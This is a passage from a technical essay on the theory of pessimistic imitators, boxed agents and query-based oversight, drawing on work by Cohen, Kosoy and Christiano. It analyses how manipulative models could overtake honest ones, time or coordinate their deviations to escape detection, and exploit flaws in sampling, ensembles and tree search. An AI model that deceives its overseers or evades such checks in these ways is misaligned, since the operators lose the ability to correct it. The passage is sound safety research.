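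To produce such a sequence, an environment must in effect run the predictor and do the opposite of what it predicts. This could plausibly happen in practice, since anyone who can see an agent's forecasts and gains from proving them wrong has a reason to do it. A world that contains the agent's computer also carries out all of the agent's calculations, along with everything else that happens.

Cohen thinks the second case is not a serious problem in theory. The imitator only has to model its mentor, and it can be bigger than the mentor. He argues that even an agent that models the whole world could leave out its own computer. As long as the computer's walls hold, "the world outside the computer, given that its walls hold" is as valid a choice for the true world-model as the world itself. The agent then doesn't have to contain a model of itself, but the rest of the world is still far larger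 than any computer in it.

With the universal prior, realizability requires only that the truth be computable. With a smaller model class, the designer assumes that the particular world or mentor falls within the class's limit. For context trees, this means assuming that nothing more than 96 bits old makes a difference. The designer can test this assumption on past data, but a good fit there doesn't show that it will hold when the system meets something new.

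Computable approximations need not agree with one another either. Two ideal universal predictors built on different machines almost surely come to agree as data accumulate, because each gives positive probability to everything the other allows. But every computable predictor rules out some computable sequence, and two of them may rule out different ones. For example, the counting rule gives the endless sequence 010101... a probability of zero. A second predictor that puts half its prior weight on the counting rule and half on the hypothesis that the bits alternate forever gives the same sequence a probability of one half. After a thousand bits of this sequence, the second predictor gives a probability close to one that the pattern will continue for another hundred bits, while the counting rule gives about $10^{-30}$, and more data will not remove the disagreement.

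If one predictor allows something that another rules out, the first assigns a positive probability to the two eventually disagreeing maximally. A developer therefore can't argue that a system is safe because it approximates the same ideal as another system that has passed its tests.

### How a manipulative model can overtake every honest one

When the truth is missing, a large head start for honest models only delays the problem. Suppose the best honest model in the class loses 0.01 nats per step compared with the truth. That is a small error, about what one would lose by giving a fair coin a 57% chance of heads. A manipulative model predicts perfectly until it deviates, but it starts 100 bits behind. If the head start is $k$ bits and the loss per step is $d$ nats, the two models have equal weight after

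$$n = \frac{k\ln 2}{d}$$

steps on average. Here that is $69.3/0.01$, or about 6,900.

| Head start of the honest model | Its loss per step | Steps until the manipulative model overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.01 nats | about 6,900 |
| 100 bits | 0.0001 nats | about 690,000 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.01 nats | about 690,000 |
| 1,000,000 bits | 0.01 nats | about 69 million |

At one step per second, the first row takes less than two hours. After another 460 steps, the manipulative model has 99 times the weight of the honest one.

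An agent that plans with the MAP model switches to the manipulative model as soon as that model has the most weight. A pessimistic imitator keeps the honest policy in its top set for longer, until the policy's share of the weight falls below $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, this takes about 1,840 further updates, and each tenfold reduction in $\alpha$ adds only 230 more. These updates may be spread over a long time, because the imitator updates only when it queries. In the original proof, the mentor's policy probably never leaves the top set, however long the imitator runs. But that argument applies only to the policy that generates the data, so it doesn't cover an honest approximation.

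A theorem from Veness and colleagues covers the case in which the truth is missing, and it illustrates the problem well. The mixture's total expected squared error is at most

$$\min_{\rho}\Bigl\{\ln\frac{1}{w_\rho} + D(\mu\,\|\,\rho)\Bigr\},$$

where $w_\rho$ is the prior weight of model $\rho$ and $D$ is the KL divergence between the true environment $\mu$ and the model over all the steps so far. For the honest model, $D$ grows by 0.01 with every step. For the manipulative one it stays at zero until the deviation. After about 6,900 steps, the manipulative model therefore gives the better bound. The theorem still guarantees good predictions up to that point, but it is now the manipulative model that supplies them.

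### When a class could contain the manipulator but not the truth

The example assumes that the class has a perfect manipulative model and no equally accurate honest one. Cohen's argument about parts of programs suggests that this is less common than it appears. Suppose the class consists of all programs within set limits on time and memory. A manipulative program in the class calculates the right prediction at each step, then outputs either that prediction or a different one. An honest program that makes the same calculation and always outputs the result needs hardly any more time or memory, and probably less. It is therefore in the class too, unless the manipulative program was right at the limit.

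The honest twin predicts as well as the manipulative model, so it doesn't lose 0.01 nats per step and is never overtaken. Its prior weight may still be lower by the $c$ bits needed to extract an honest prediction. That disadvantage stays the same until the manipulative model deviates. A pessimistic imitator could cope with it with a small enough $\alpha$, provided $c$ is not too large.

This reasoning holds even if the truth itself exceeds the limits. Whichever program within the limits predicts best, a version of it that always reports its real prediction should need about the same resources. The example needs a class that can contain a model without its honest version. A handful of trained networks is such a class. The architecture may well allow parameters for the honest version, but if training has produced the manipulative network and not the honest one, the learner has no honest version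 to compare it with. On this point, it is therefore safer to limit resources uniformly than to restrict the class to whatever a search happens to find.

### Memory and the size of the environment

The boxed agent's safety proof depends on a similar comparison, but of memory instead of length. It assumes that representing the outside world during an episode takes extra memory (the Space Requirements Assumption). In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on whether modelling a larger environment takes more memory, which is a looser version of the assumption.

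They used the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks for learning agents. For each of ten tasks, they picked the agent with the smallest network from the neural-network agents that scored above the median. They used the width of its widest hidden layer as a stand-in for memory, and the number of variables in the task's state for the size of the environment. These are six of the ten.

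| Task | Variables in the state | Width of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 24 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar lander, continuous controls | 8 | 128 |
| Two-legged walker | 24 | 400 |
| Two-legged walker, harder terrain | 24 | 1,600 |

Width clearly tends to rise with the size of the state. Cohen and colleagues present this trend mainly to show that the assumption is testable. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, because the number of variables in those tasks is a poor measure of the environment's size. They wanted to compare pairs of environments in which one strictly contains the other, as the proof requires, but they found no data on such pairs.

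The figures have other weaknesses. People chose these widths, often by habit, and nobody tried to find the smallest network that would work. The assumption is about world-models, but many of the networks choose actions or estimate future rewards and never had to predict the environment. The two walkers have the same number of variables but differ in width by a factor of four, so either the stand-in for size misses something important or the programmers preferred different widths. Most importantly, the proof requires the benign model to be smaller than every accurate model that isn't benign, even if only by one memory cell, and a general trend across ten unrelated tasks can't establish that.

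Even if the assumption is true, the boxed agent's memory penalty cannot separate the benign settings of a fixed-size network from the dangerous ones, since they all use the same amount of memory. A designer could restore the penalty by training networks of several sizes. Suppose a network carries information from one step to the next in units that each store 32 bits. With 64 units it has 2,048 one-bit cells, and with 400 units it has 12,800. If every cell divides the prior weight by ten, the larger network starts with a penalty about 35,700 bits larger and has to predict much better to make up for it.

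But the penalty still has no effect among networks of the winning size. If an accurate model of the room needs 50 units and the smallest available network has 64, the remaining 14 units provide 448 bits for representing the outside world without increasing the penalty. The designer could offer networks that differ by a single unit, but training would then have to find the best parameters at every size. Otherwise, the smaller benign network might lose only because its training went badly.

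## Whether sampling keeps the true model in play

The pessimistic agent and the pessimistic imitator can tolerate a heavily weighted manipulative model because a truthful model in the same set can block it. An exact learner has the weight of every model, so it can always find the truthful one. A practical learner usually has to draw models at random or train several networks, and the resulting set may not include the truthful model.

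### Drawing models at random

Suppose an imitator considers three policies that have agreed so far. Two are manipulative, with posterior weights of 0.60 and 0.35, and the third is the mentor's own policy, with a weight of 0.05. At the next step, both manipulative policies give a harmful action a probability of 0.9, while the mentor's policy gives it 0.001.

Under the exact rule, the mentor's policy stays in the top set if $\alpha$ is at most 0.05. The imitator then takes the harmful action by itself with probability 0.001 and queries the mentor about 90% of the time.

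Suppose instead that the imitator draws $k$ policies independently, in proportion to their weights, and treats these as its top set. It fails to draw the mentor's policy with probability $0.95^k$. When that happens, all the policies it has drawn agree, so it doesn't query, and it takes the harmful action with probability 0.9.

| Policies drawn | Chance of missing the mentor's policy | Total probability of the harmful action |
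|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.855 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.540 |
| 90 | 1% | 0.011 |
| 270 | one in a million | 0.002 |
| Exact rule, $\alpha \le 0.05$ | 0 | 0.002 |

In general, if the true policy has posterior weight $w$ and we want to miss it with a probability of at most $\eta$, we need about

$$k \approx \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{w}$$

draws. For a 1% chance of missing it, that is $4.6/w$. A true policy with a weight of one in a million needs 4.6 million draws, and one with a weight of $2^{-100}$ needs about $6\times10^{30}$.

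Most of these draws repeat a policy already drawn. In 90 draws, the policy with weight 0.60 comes up about 54 times and the one with weight 0.35 about 31 times. If the imitator could exclude policies it had already drawn, three draws would be enough.

The example is also unusually hard because both manipulative policies err at the same step. Any policy that predicts correctly at that step can veto the harmful action, even if it deviates later. If only the policy with weight 0.60 erred, ten draws would fail only if all ten produced that policy, a 0.6% chance. Random sampling therefore works well when policies err at different steps, but poorly when policies holding most of the weight err at the same one.

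The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter already uses random draws, but only to decide when to query. If the correct world-model and the correct model of the mentor each have a weight of 5%, the agent draws the correct pair about once in 400 steps. Such rare draws may delay a useful query, but they don't stop a world-model from blocking an action, because the agent still calculates its worst case over the exact set of world-models.

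Even the exact rule can exclude the true model if $\alpha$ is too large. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* imagined ten billion policies with equal weights, where one is the mentor's and the rest are planners with various goals. The mentor keeps a hammer ready to smash the machine if it does anything unexpected, so every planner acts as the mentor would until the mentor is distracted. Then the planners all choose the same action, which kills the mentor.

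With $\alpha=10^{-4}$, the top set has room for 10,000 of these policies. The rule breaks ties arbitrarily, so the mentor's policy has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. With $\alpha=10^{-11}$, the set includes all ten billion, so the imitator queries the mentor in time. Cohen found the example reasonable and answered that $\alpha$ has to be small enough. The imitator would need 46 billion random draws to be 99% sure of including the mentor's policy. Later queries couldn't correct the mistake, because a dead mentor does nothing and the imitator would eventually conclude that the mentor's policy had always been to do nothing from that point on.

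### How many queries the truth may need

A learner that keeps the true model in its set may still have to query the mentor too often to be useful. Christiano described a case in which this is unavoidable. The learner has $N$ equally likely hypotheses about a deterministic mentor, only one of which is correct, and faces $N$ decisions.

On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, the same catastrophic action looks best under every hypothesis except the correct one. On each of the other decisions, the right action looks best under nearly all the hypotheses but catastrophic under a single wrong one.

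The learner sees one objection every time and can't tell whether it is the true one, so it must query on every decision. The number of queries grows as $1/w$, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen pointed out that the decisions are not exactly alike, because queries gradually eliminate wrong hypotheses, but he agreed with the conclusion. His own bound is worse than $1/w$.

The query rule that Kosoy sketches avoids most of these queries if manipulative hypotheses are rare. As the previous section said, it needs roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$ queries, where $\varepsilon$ is the upper limit on the combined prior weight of the manipulative hypotheses and $\delta$ is the lower limit on the true hypothesis's prior weight. With two possible actions, 0 and 1, and deterministic hypotheses, the rule works as follows.

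1. Discard every hypothesis with a prior weight below $\delta$.
2. Before each decision, let $p_0$ be the combined prior weight of the remaining hypotheses that predict 0, and $p_1$ that of the hypotheses that predict 1.
3. Output 0 if $p_0 > p_1+\varepsilon$ or if no remaining hypothesis predicts 1. Output 1 in the reverse case.
4. Otherwise query the mentor, and discard every hypothesis that predicted the wrong action.

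If $p_0$ exceeds $p_1$ by more than $\varepsilon$, the output would still be 0 if every manipulative hypothesis were removed. The honest hypotheses alone would therefore have produced the same output, which Kosoy assumes is safe.

The rule triggers a query only when the two sides have nearly equal weight, so each query removes about half of the remaining weight, whichever side is wrong. After about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries, the remaining weight is close to $\varepsilon$. Each later query removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least $\delta$, so there can be only about $\varepsilon/\delta$ more.

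With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the halving takes about 7 queries and the rest about 100, for a total of about 107. The formula is approximate, and a more careful count gives an upper limit of 183, because the weight may still be somewhat above $\varepsilon$ when the halving ends. A mentor could answer either number of questions in a day. If $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$, the total is about $1.3\times10^{30}$, and at one answer per second the mentor would need $4\times10^{22}$ years.

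The formula matches Christiano's conclusion about his hard case, where almost all the weight is on manipulative hypotheses, so $\varepsilon$ is close to one, $\delta$ is $1/N$, and the ratio is about $N$. Kosoy's improvement comes from separating manipulative hypotheses from merely mistaken ones, which add only to the logarithm, however many there are.

Christiano accepted that this settles the number of queries for a deterministic mentor. For a mentor who acts partly at random, he expected the number to grow as the square of the ratio, because a manipulative hypothesis could shift the probabilities by small amounts that are harder to detect. A ratio of 100 would mean about 10,000 queries. Cohen was less sure that the argument would extend so easily, because probabilities can shrink towards zero and still add up to infinity, which can't happen if every probability is exactly zero or one.

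The rule also requires the designers to know $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which Kosoy admits is not easy. She also points out a gap in the safety assumption, since a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. One could instead assume that any dangerous strategy would take a long program to describe, even given the mentor's policy, but she does not work this out.

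### Whether manipulative models would err at different times

The answer now depends on the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that it is $2^{100}$ or more. Kosoy at first replied that a ratio that large would mean we were almost certainly living in a manipulative simulation, but she later withdrew this argument.

Cohen expects a much less extreme ratio. He argues that honest models are shorter, and he also thinks that a single query will often expose many manipulative models at once. Some moments offer far more influence than others, so a good share of the models should choose the same moments. Models with different goals must also make different false predictions to have different effects. The number of queries could then grow roughly with the logarithm of the factor by which the manipulative weight must fall. For example, if each query removed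 a tenth of that weight, about 660 queries would reduce it by a factor of $2^{100}$.

Christiano replied that competent manipulators would avoid moments when many others are likely to act. If the chance of discovery at the best moment is 99.99%, a slightly less valuable moment with little chance of discovery is better. Suppose there are two billion manipulative models and the mentor can answer only a billion questions. Then for at least one of the two billion best opportunities, the learner has at most a 50% chance of querying the mentor. A competent model could use that opportunity, so we should expect to lose at least half of what the two-billionth-best opportunity is worth.

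Cohen objected that the pessimistic imitator queries whenever a manipulative model deviates, after the models have committed, so it doesn't choose in advance which moments to check. If $\alpha$ is small enough, no model can succeed unless others deviate first, until the operators lose patience and raise $\alpha$. A model that goes first loses its weight at once, and the benefit goes to a model with some other goal. Spreading out their deviations is therefore a public good for manipulative models, because it would help them as a group but none of them has an incentive to provide it.

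Hubinger wondered whether the models could solve this problem by cooperating. They might all copy the mentor until the learner no longer consulted the true policy, and then deviate together. Cohen answered that with a small enough $\alpha$ the learner never stops consulting the true policy, because that policy is very unlikely to lose much of its weight. Another commenter suggested that a manipulative model might prefer any other manipulator's success to its own almost certain failure. Cohen thought few models would, since a world that served some other model's goal would probably contain very little that they valued.

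Cohen seems right about safety and Christiano about the burden of answering queries. The exact rule catches every deviation, but only if somebody answers every query, and neither man can show how many there would be. Cohen's replies also depend on exact weights. A learner that samples its top set doesn't catch every deviation, so models can deviate together unnoticed even before the true policy loses weight. In the example with ten draws, the learner would miss such a deviation about 60% of the time.

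### What it costs to run many hypotheses

Queries use the mentor's time, and running many hypotheses uses computing power. Christiano expects efficient learning algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, as a trained neural network does. Kosoy's rule has to run every hypothesis that still matters, which Christiano estimates multiplies the computing power needed for each prediction by about $\varepsilon/\delta$. At a ratio of 100, a system would need about a hundred times as much computing power as a competitor that used one network, even if it hardly ever queried.

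Some recent systems need this extra computation only during training. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded data, using $N$ neural world-models and a pessimistic subset of $k$ of them. Training time grows in proportion to $N$, because each update uses predictions from all the models, but the finished policy takes little compute to run. A pessimistic imitator can't save compute this way, because it has to compare its policies at every step to decide whether to query.

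Kosoy doubts that an efficient learner must be limited to one hypothesis, because a manipulative model must itself be efficient to compete, yet it has to track at least two possibilities: its own plan and the world it is trying to deceive. Christiano replies that the model's task is easier than the learner's, because the model considers only a few hypotheses and may reach them by deduction, whereas the learner needs a method broad enough to find them all.

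Kosoy replied that the learner doesn't need to find all of them, as long as it finds the true one. She hopes for a principle of transitivity: if the learner finds a hypothesis that has found another, then the learner has found that one too. This would change the outcome in the example with three policies, because both manipulative policies have to work out what the mentor would do, so a single draw of either would also provide the mentor's policy. Kosoy had no proof of such a principle, and it runs into the same difficulty as Cohen's argument about honest models, since nobody knows how to extract a planner's real beliefs.

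She also suggested searching more directly for a model that predicts differently. For every prediction, one could train a second model to make the opposite prediction, and compare how long training took or how large the second model's parameters became. If the opposite prediction was almost as easy to learn, the learner should query. This avoids wasteful repeated draws, but it requires a training run for each decision, and local search could still miss the true model.

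### Networks that share their errors

An ensemble of neural networks, each trained from a different random starting point, is a substitute for sampling that takes less compute. Kosoy thought this could plausibly give something like the top $N$ models of the posterior. Mingard and colleagues lend her some support, having found that networks trained from many random starts produced patterns of answers about as often as the Bayesian posterior predicts. But even an ensemble that matched the posterior perfectly would only be as good as independent draws, so it would need about $4.6/w$ networks for a 99% chance of including the true model.

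Real ensembles might do worse than that. The networks in an ensemble have the same architecture and usually learn from the same data, so they share any resulting biases. A reader of Cohen's post raised this worry about shared errors, and Cohen accepted it. The reader wouldn't have been surprised if all the networks had similar errors and none represented anything like the mentor, even without a manipulator coordinating this. The reader still thought an ensemble was safer than a single network, but only as a way to reduce the problem.

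A calculation shows why correlation matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a flaw in the training method prevents it from ever producing the mentor's policy. Otherwise, each network has an independent 5% chance of being that policy.

| Networks in the ensemble | Chance of missing the truth, no shared flaw | Chance of missing the truth, possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 68% |
| 90 | 1% | 21% |
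| 1,000 | less than $10^{-22}$ | 20% |

Adding networks to an ensemble quickly eliminates the risk that they all miss the true model by chance, but doesn't change the risk that they all miss it because of a shared flaw. Developers who assume the networks fail independently will greatly overestimate how likely a large ensemble is to include the true model.

Hubinger thought there was strong evidence that models from the same basic training process behave very similarly. He also cited evidence that large networks vary little from one training run to the next, and that this variation probably continues to shrink as networks grow. If so, agreement among networks becomes less informative as they become more capable. The networks might be becoming similar because they are all approaching the truth, which would be good news, but we can't infer that from their similarity alone.

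One possible shared error is a wrong goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn a proxy goal which matches the intended one during training but not afterwards, and explores whether letting such agents ask for help improves the outcome. If the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal, every network in an ensemble may learn it, and the networks would then agree when the agent should ask for help.

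Christiano raised a related problem with the queries. If many copies of a safe system are running, the same situation could make them all stop and wait for a human at once, and the waiting could do harm. In response, Kosoy proposed beginning with a single AI project that researches how to organize a world with many such systems, instead of trying to supervise trillions of robots from the start.

### What an ensemble has to cover

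By 2024, Cohen himself was warning against relying too readily on ensembles. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider agents that maximize reward but must stay close, in KL divergence, to an imitation of a trusted person, the mentor. They propose using the pessimistic imitator as that imitation. As long as the mentor's policy is in the imitator's top set, any agent within a given distance of the imitator is also within that distance of the mentor. The proof takes one line, because the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives an action is never greater than the mentor's.

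Replacing the top set with an ensemble that doesn't contain the mentor's policy removes the guarantee. Suppose the mentor would never take a certain action. With the mentor's policy in the set, the minimum probability of that action is zero, so taking it would give the agent an infinite KL divergence. In an ensemble without that policy, the lowest probability from any network might be one in a thousand. The agent could then take the action with certainty at a KL divergence of $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, which a limit of 10 nats would permit.

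Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say it is still an open question how to approximate the pessimistic imitator with a practical amount of computation. An ensemble "may be a step in the right direction", but where catastrophes are possible they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant modes of the posterior. A mode is a peak in the posterior, roughly a cluster of similar models with a lot of weight. This condition is demanding because a cluster with less weight than the others can still be relevant. In the example with three policies, an ensemble could cover the two largest clusters and 95% of the weight and still contain no model that could veto the harmful action.

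Current ensemble methods were designed for other purposes and rely on weaker arguments. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces the posterior with $N$ learned models, each weighted $1/N$, and cites earlier research for the claim that such an ensemble captures the posterior's modes. The agent maximizes its average reward over the models, not the worst case, so no single model can rule out an action.

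The same paper measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of the models' predictions. This is a reasonable measure of general disagreement, but it would be a poor trigger for queries. If one model out of $N$ predicts 0 and all the others predict 1, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{N}\Bigr)},$$

which is 0.30 for ten models, 0.10 for a hundred and 0.01 for ten thousand. A larger ensemble is more likely to include the true model, but the standard deviation gives that model less influence. The minimum stays at zero for any size of ensemble.

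For imitation, *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains several predictors on slightly perturbed copies of the demonstrations. It treats each predictor as an approximate sample from the posterior and uses the spread of the predictors to estimate how uncertain the learner should be about each action. The paper proves that this estimate is correct in simple settings but notes that it may not be exact in general. Even a perfect estimate of the spread wouldn't show whether a low-weight model's disagreement with the others was justified.

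### Pessimistic learners that people have built

Cohen and colleagues ran the exact imitator on a small problem. The mentor works for a travel agency and has three clients. When a client needs a restaurant, the mentor sends her team four yes-or-no requirements, such as whether it should have a Michelin star. She chooses each answer at random, saying yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the requirement. That makes twelve unknown probabilities and $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible policies. A client quits if the recommendations become at least a hundred times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the correct set.

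Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator with $\alpha=10^{-14}$ averaged 487 queries per run, and no client quit. Clients need a recommendation at about three in eight steps, so the imitator handled about 96% of requests by itself. If all the policies start with equal weight, the theorem limits the expected sum of cubed query probabilities to about $2\times10^{50}$, but that sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of this length anyway.

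This supports Cohen's view that the worst-case bounds are far too pessimistic about ordinary mistakes. But the imitator could keep exact weights only because its beliefs about the twelve probabilities are independent of one another, so it needs to store only 36 numbers, three for each probability. The wrong policies also have fixed errors that the mentor's choices eventually reveal. None of them copies the mentor perfectly until a chosen step and then deviates, so we can't infer from these runs how many queries manipulative policies would cause.

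The pessimistic agent is harder to build, and Cohen and Hutter say it is tractable only with very simple models. A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, trained an approximate version with Cohen as its mentor. According to *how teams went about their research at ai safety camp*, the team showed that an agent can learn safely if it has a safe mentor and is pessimistic about unknown situations. *Pessimistic Agents*, a code repository published by j-bernardi that appears to be the team's, replaces the Bayesian world-models and mentor models with a probability distribution over Q-values, where a Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects from an action. The agent uses a low quantile of this distribution, a value that the true one probably exceeds, instead of the worst case over a set of models.

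An approximation can lose the true model's veto even if it gets the mean and standard deviation right, because the quantile also depends on the shape of the distribution. Suppose that models with a combined weight of 0.95 give an action a value of 1, and the true model, with a weight of 0.05, gives it 0. The exact 1% quantile is 0, so an agent that uses it avoids the action. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation has a 1% quantile of 0.44, so an agent that used the bell curve would prefer this action to a safe one worth 0.40.

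Other researchers have tested ensembles that query when their members disagree. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues, in which an imitator hands control to the demonstrator if its networks disagree enough or if its choice differs too much from the demonstrator's. This made the imitator more robust. But the environment restarted after a failure, as in the other experiments of this kind that Cohen and colleagues review. An error shared by all the networks would therefore have ended only one episode, and the imitator could then have learned from it and tried again.

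## Whether shortened search opens new routes to manipulation

Sampling and ensembles affect which hypotheses an agent holds, but the agent must then use those hypotheses to plan its actions. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen argued that perfect planning is harmless. An expectimax planner returns the plan that scores best under the predictions it receives, and nothing inside it could prefer a different plan. Cohen knew of nobody who claimed that a perfect planner could introduce a manipulator, and he wasn't sure what such a claim would mean. He concluded that the danger lies in prediction and that solutions should be tested there.

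This seems right for exact planning. But a practical planner examines only a tiny fraction of the possible futures, so its choice also depends on which ones it examines. Two planners with identical predictions can choose different actions, and a planner can choose a plan because of a mistake in its search.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

The usual replacement for exact planning comes from computer Go. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how early Go programs struggled because judging a position took slow calculations of territory, whereas chess programs could score one quickly. Some programmers tried playing random moves to the end of the game and recording who won. In 2003, Bouzy and Helmstetter found that a program could choose fairly reasonable moves this way. In 2006, programmers combined the random games with a search tree that grows as the program runs, and Go programs became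 much better.

MC-AIXI-CTW, the context-tree agent from an earlier section, plans with a version of this method that Veness and colleagues call ρUCT. It extends UCT, a popular form of Monte Carlo tree search, to environments where the whole history may matter. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same agent, explains that each node of the tree represents a possible history $h$ and stores an estimate $\hat V(h)$ of future reward and a count $T(h)$ of visits so far. The search repeats the following steps until it runs out of time.

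1. Start from the present history. If some action is still untried, try it. Otherwise take the action $a$ with the highest score,
$$\hat V(ha) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$
where estimates are on a scale from 0 to 1 and $C$ is a constant.
2. Draw an observation and a reward at random from the agent's model, and move to the node for the longer history. Repeat both steps while the history is already in the tree.
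3. At a history that is not in the tree, add a node for it. Then finish the run with simple moves, such as random ones, up to the planning horizon.
4. Add up the rewards, and update the average and the count at every node along the path.

When time is up, the agent takes the action with the best estimate. The square root in the score raises the scores of actions that the search has rarely tried. For example, after 100 visits to a node, action A might average 0.60 over 90 tries and action B 0.50 over 10. With $C=0.5$, their scores are 0.71 and 0.84, so the search tries B next. A larger $C$ spreads the runs over more actions and produces a bushier tree.

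Veness and colleagues note that in step 2, the imagined observations must count as evidence within the run, because the agent would have learned from them by then. If a run begins with an observation that only one hypothesis predicted, the rest of that run follows that hypothesis. This lets the agent account for the value of gathering information, as an exact Bayesian planner would.

### What convergence leaves open

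Given enough time, the estimates converge to the values that are correct according to the agent's model, so a perfect search with a manipulative model still gives a manipulated plan. In the limit, the planner therefore has the property that Cohen described, since it adds nothing to the predictions. But we can't infer from convergence how good the choice is after a thousand runs, or a billion. The earlier example, with ten actions, ten outcomes and twenty steps, had $10^{40}$ possible futures, and a thousand runs examine at most a thousand of them.

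The search can perform very badly in the worst case. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) points out that the square-root term comes from a formula for independent rewards with a fixed distribution. Inside a tree, the rewards at a node depend on choices further down, and those choices change as the search proceeds. The term may therefore understate how much better an action could be.

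They showed how badly this can go in a simple environment where the agent can stop or continue at each of $D$ steps. With $D=20$, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping after one step gives 0.90, and so on down to zero. Continuing all the way gives 1. Every early result suggests that continuing is a mistake, so the search keeps returning to the options that stop early.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proofs and extended them to the kind of search that AlphaZero uses. If $m_d$ is the number of runs that have passed through the node after $d$ steps by the time the search first finds the best reward, then

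$$m_{d-1} \ge \left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2,$$

where $c$ is a small constant that controls exploration. With $c=2$ and $D=20$, a node with 4,000 visits needs 10,000 at the node above it, 62,500 at the next, then 2.4 million, then 3.7 billion. Their general formula gives a minimum of $2^{256}$ runs, or about $10^{77}$, before the search finds the best reward. Checking every path of that length would take about a million. For UCT itself the bound is a tower of exponentials that gets taller as $D$ increases.

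These bounds assume that the search starts with no preference between the two actions, whereas AlphaZero's network suggests promising moves. Orseau and Munos also note that a search could avoid the bound in a deterministic environment by never visiting the same end state twice. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2024) tries a different search method on the same environment but warns that such examples don't show which method is better in general. Still, the result shows that proving a search converges isn't enough to conclude that it is close to exact planning without a bound on how long convergence takes.

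In this environment every prediction is accurate. The planner fails only because of the order in which it encounters the rewards. Someone who knew how the planner searched could arrange a real situation the same way to hide an option from it, without making its world-model inaccurate.

### Looking ahead too few steps

The simplest way to shorten a search is to stop it after a fixed number of steps, such as ten. The boxed agent's objective is still episodic under this limit. If none of an episode's rewards depends on what the agent does to the outside world, the sum of the first ten rewards doesn't either, so the agent still has nothing to gain outside the room.

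Limiting the agent's search to ten steps makes it less competent. It assigns no value to an action whose reward arrives only on step eleven, so the proof that it eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor no longer applies.

Shortened search may also remove a reason for caution, which is that the agent normally loses reward when the operator opens the door. If the operator takes fifteen steps to decide to leave, a planner that looks ten steps ahead won't link its own words to that loss. The agent has no incentive to send the operator out, but it might do so by accident.

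The pessimistic agent plans for an unlimited future with discounted rewards, so any limit on search depth leaves out some future rewards. If each step's reward counts for 99% as much as the one before, a planner that looks 100 steps ahead ignores up to 37% of the possible value, and it must look about 460 steps ahead to bring that below 1%.

### Choosing among noisy estimates

A planner that samples futures can only roughly estimate how good each plan is, so the plan with the highest estimate, which it picks, is often overestimated. If 1,000 plans are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the best-looking plan will on average appear about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. With a million plans, the figure is 4.9. Reducing the standard deviation tenfold requires averaging over a hundred times as many runs.

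The bias is worse if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose an agent chooses among 100 familiar plans, each worth 0.50 and estimated with errors of about 0.01, and 100 unusual plans, each worth 0.40 and estimated with errors of about 0.10. The highest estimate will be about 0.53 for the familiar plans and about 0.65 for the unusual ones. The agent will almost always choose an unusual plan, although every unusual plan is worse than every familiar one. It therefore tends to favour plans it evaluates poorly, which a designer would want a cautious agent to avoid.

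Random sampling error can give a manipulative hypothesis more influence than its posterior weight justifies. In an earlier example, action A gave a reward of 0.50 and action B gave 0.45, and a manipulative model falsely predicted zero for A. Suppose that model now has a posterior weight of only 0.05. An exact planner values A at 0.475 and takes it. A sampling planner draws each predicted reward for A from one of the two models, and it takes B if it happens to draw from the manipulative model too often.

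| Runs for each action | Chance that the agent takes B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% |
| 20 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | less than one in a billion |

With 20 runs, a model that should have had no effect changes the planner's choice about once in thirteen attempts. The noise can also reduce a model's influence. If the manipulative model had a weight of 0.2, it would completely control an exact planner, but the planner with 20 runs would still choose A about 21% of the time.

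A designer can correct the bias towards lucky estimates by evaluating the winning plan again with fresh runs, because the new runs don't share the luck of the first ones. This doesn't help if the evaluation is wrong in the same way every time, which is more likely when a neural network supplies part of it.

### A value estimate at the edge of the search

Like AlphaZero, a planner can use a neural network's estimate at the edge of its search tree. If it looks $k$ steps ahead, it scores a plan by

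$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_k + v(h_k),$$

where $v(h_k)$ is the network's estimate of all the reward still to come after history $h_k$. This largely cures the short-sightedness of a plain depth limit, but what "still to come" covers depends on how someone trained the network.

A common training method adjusts $v$ at each step towards a target, which is the next reward plus the network's own estimate one step later. At the last step of an episode, the target should be the final reward alone. If the programmer treats all the agent's experience as one stream, the target also includes the estimate for the start of the next episode. The network then learns to value histories that lead to high rewards in later episodes.

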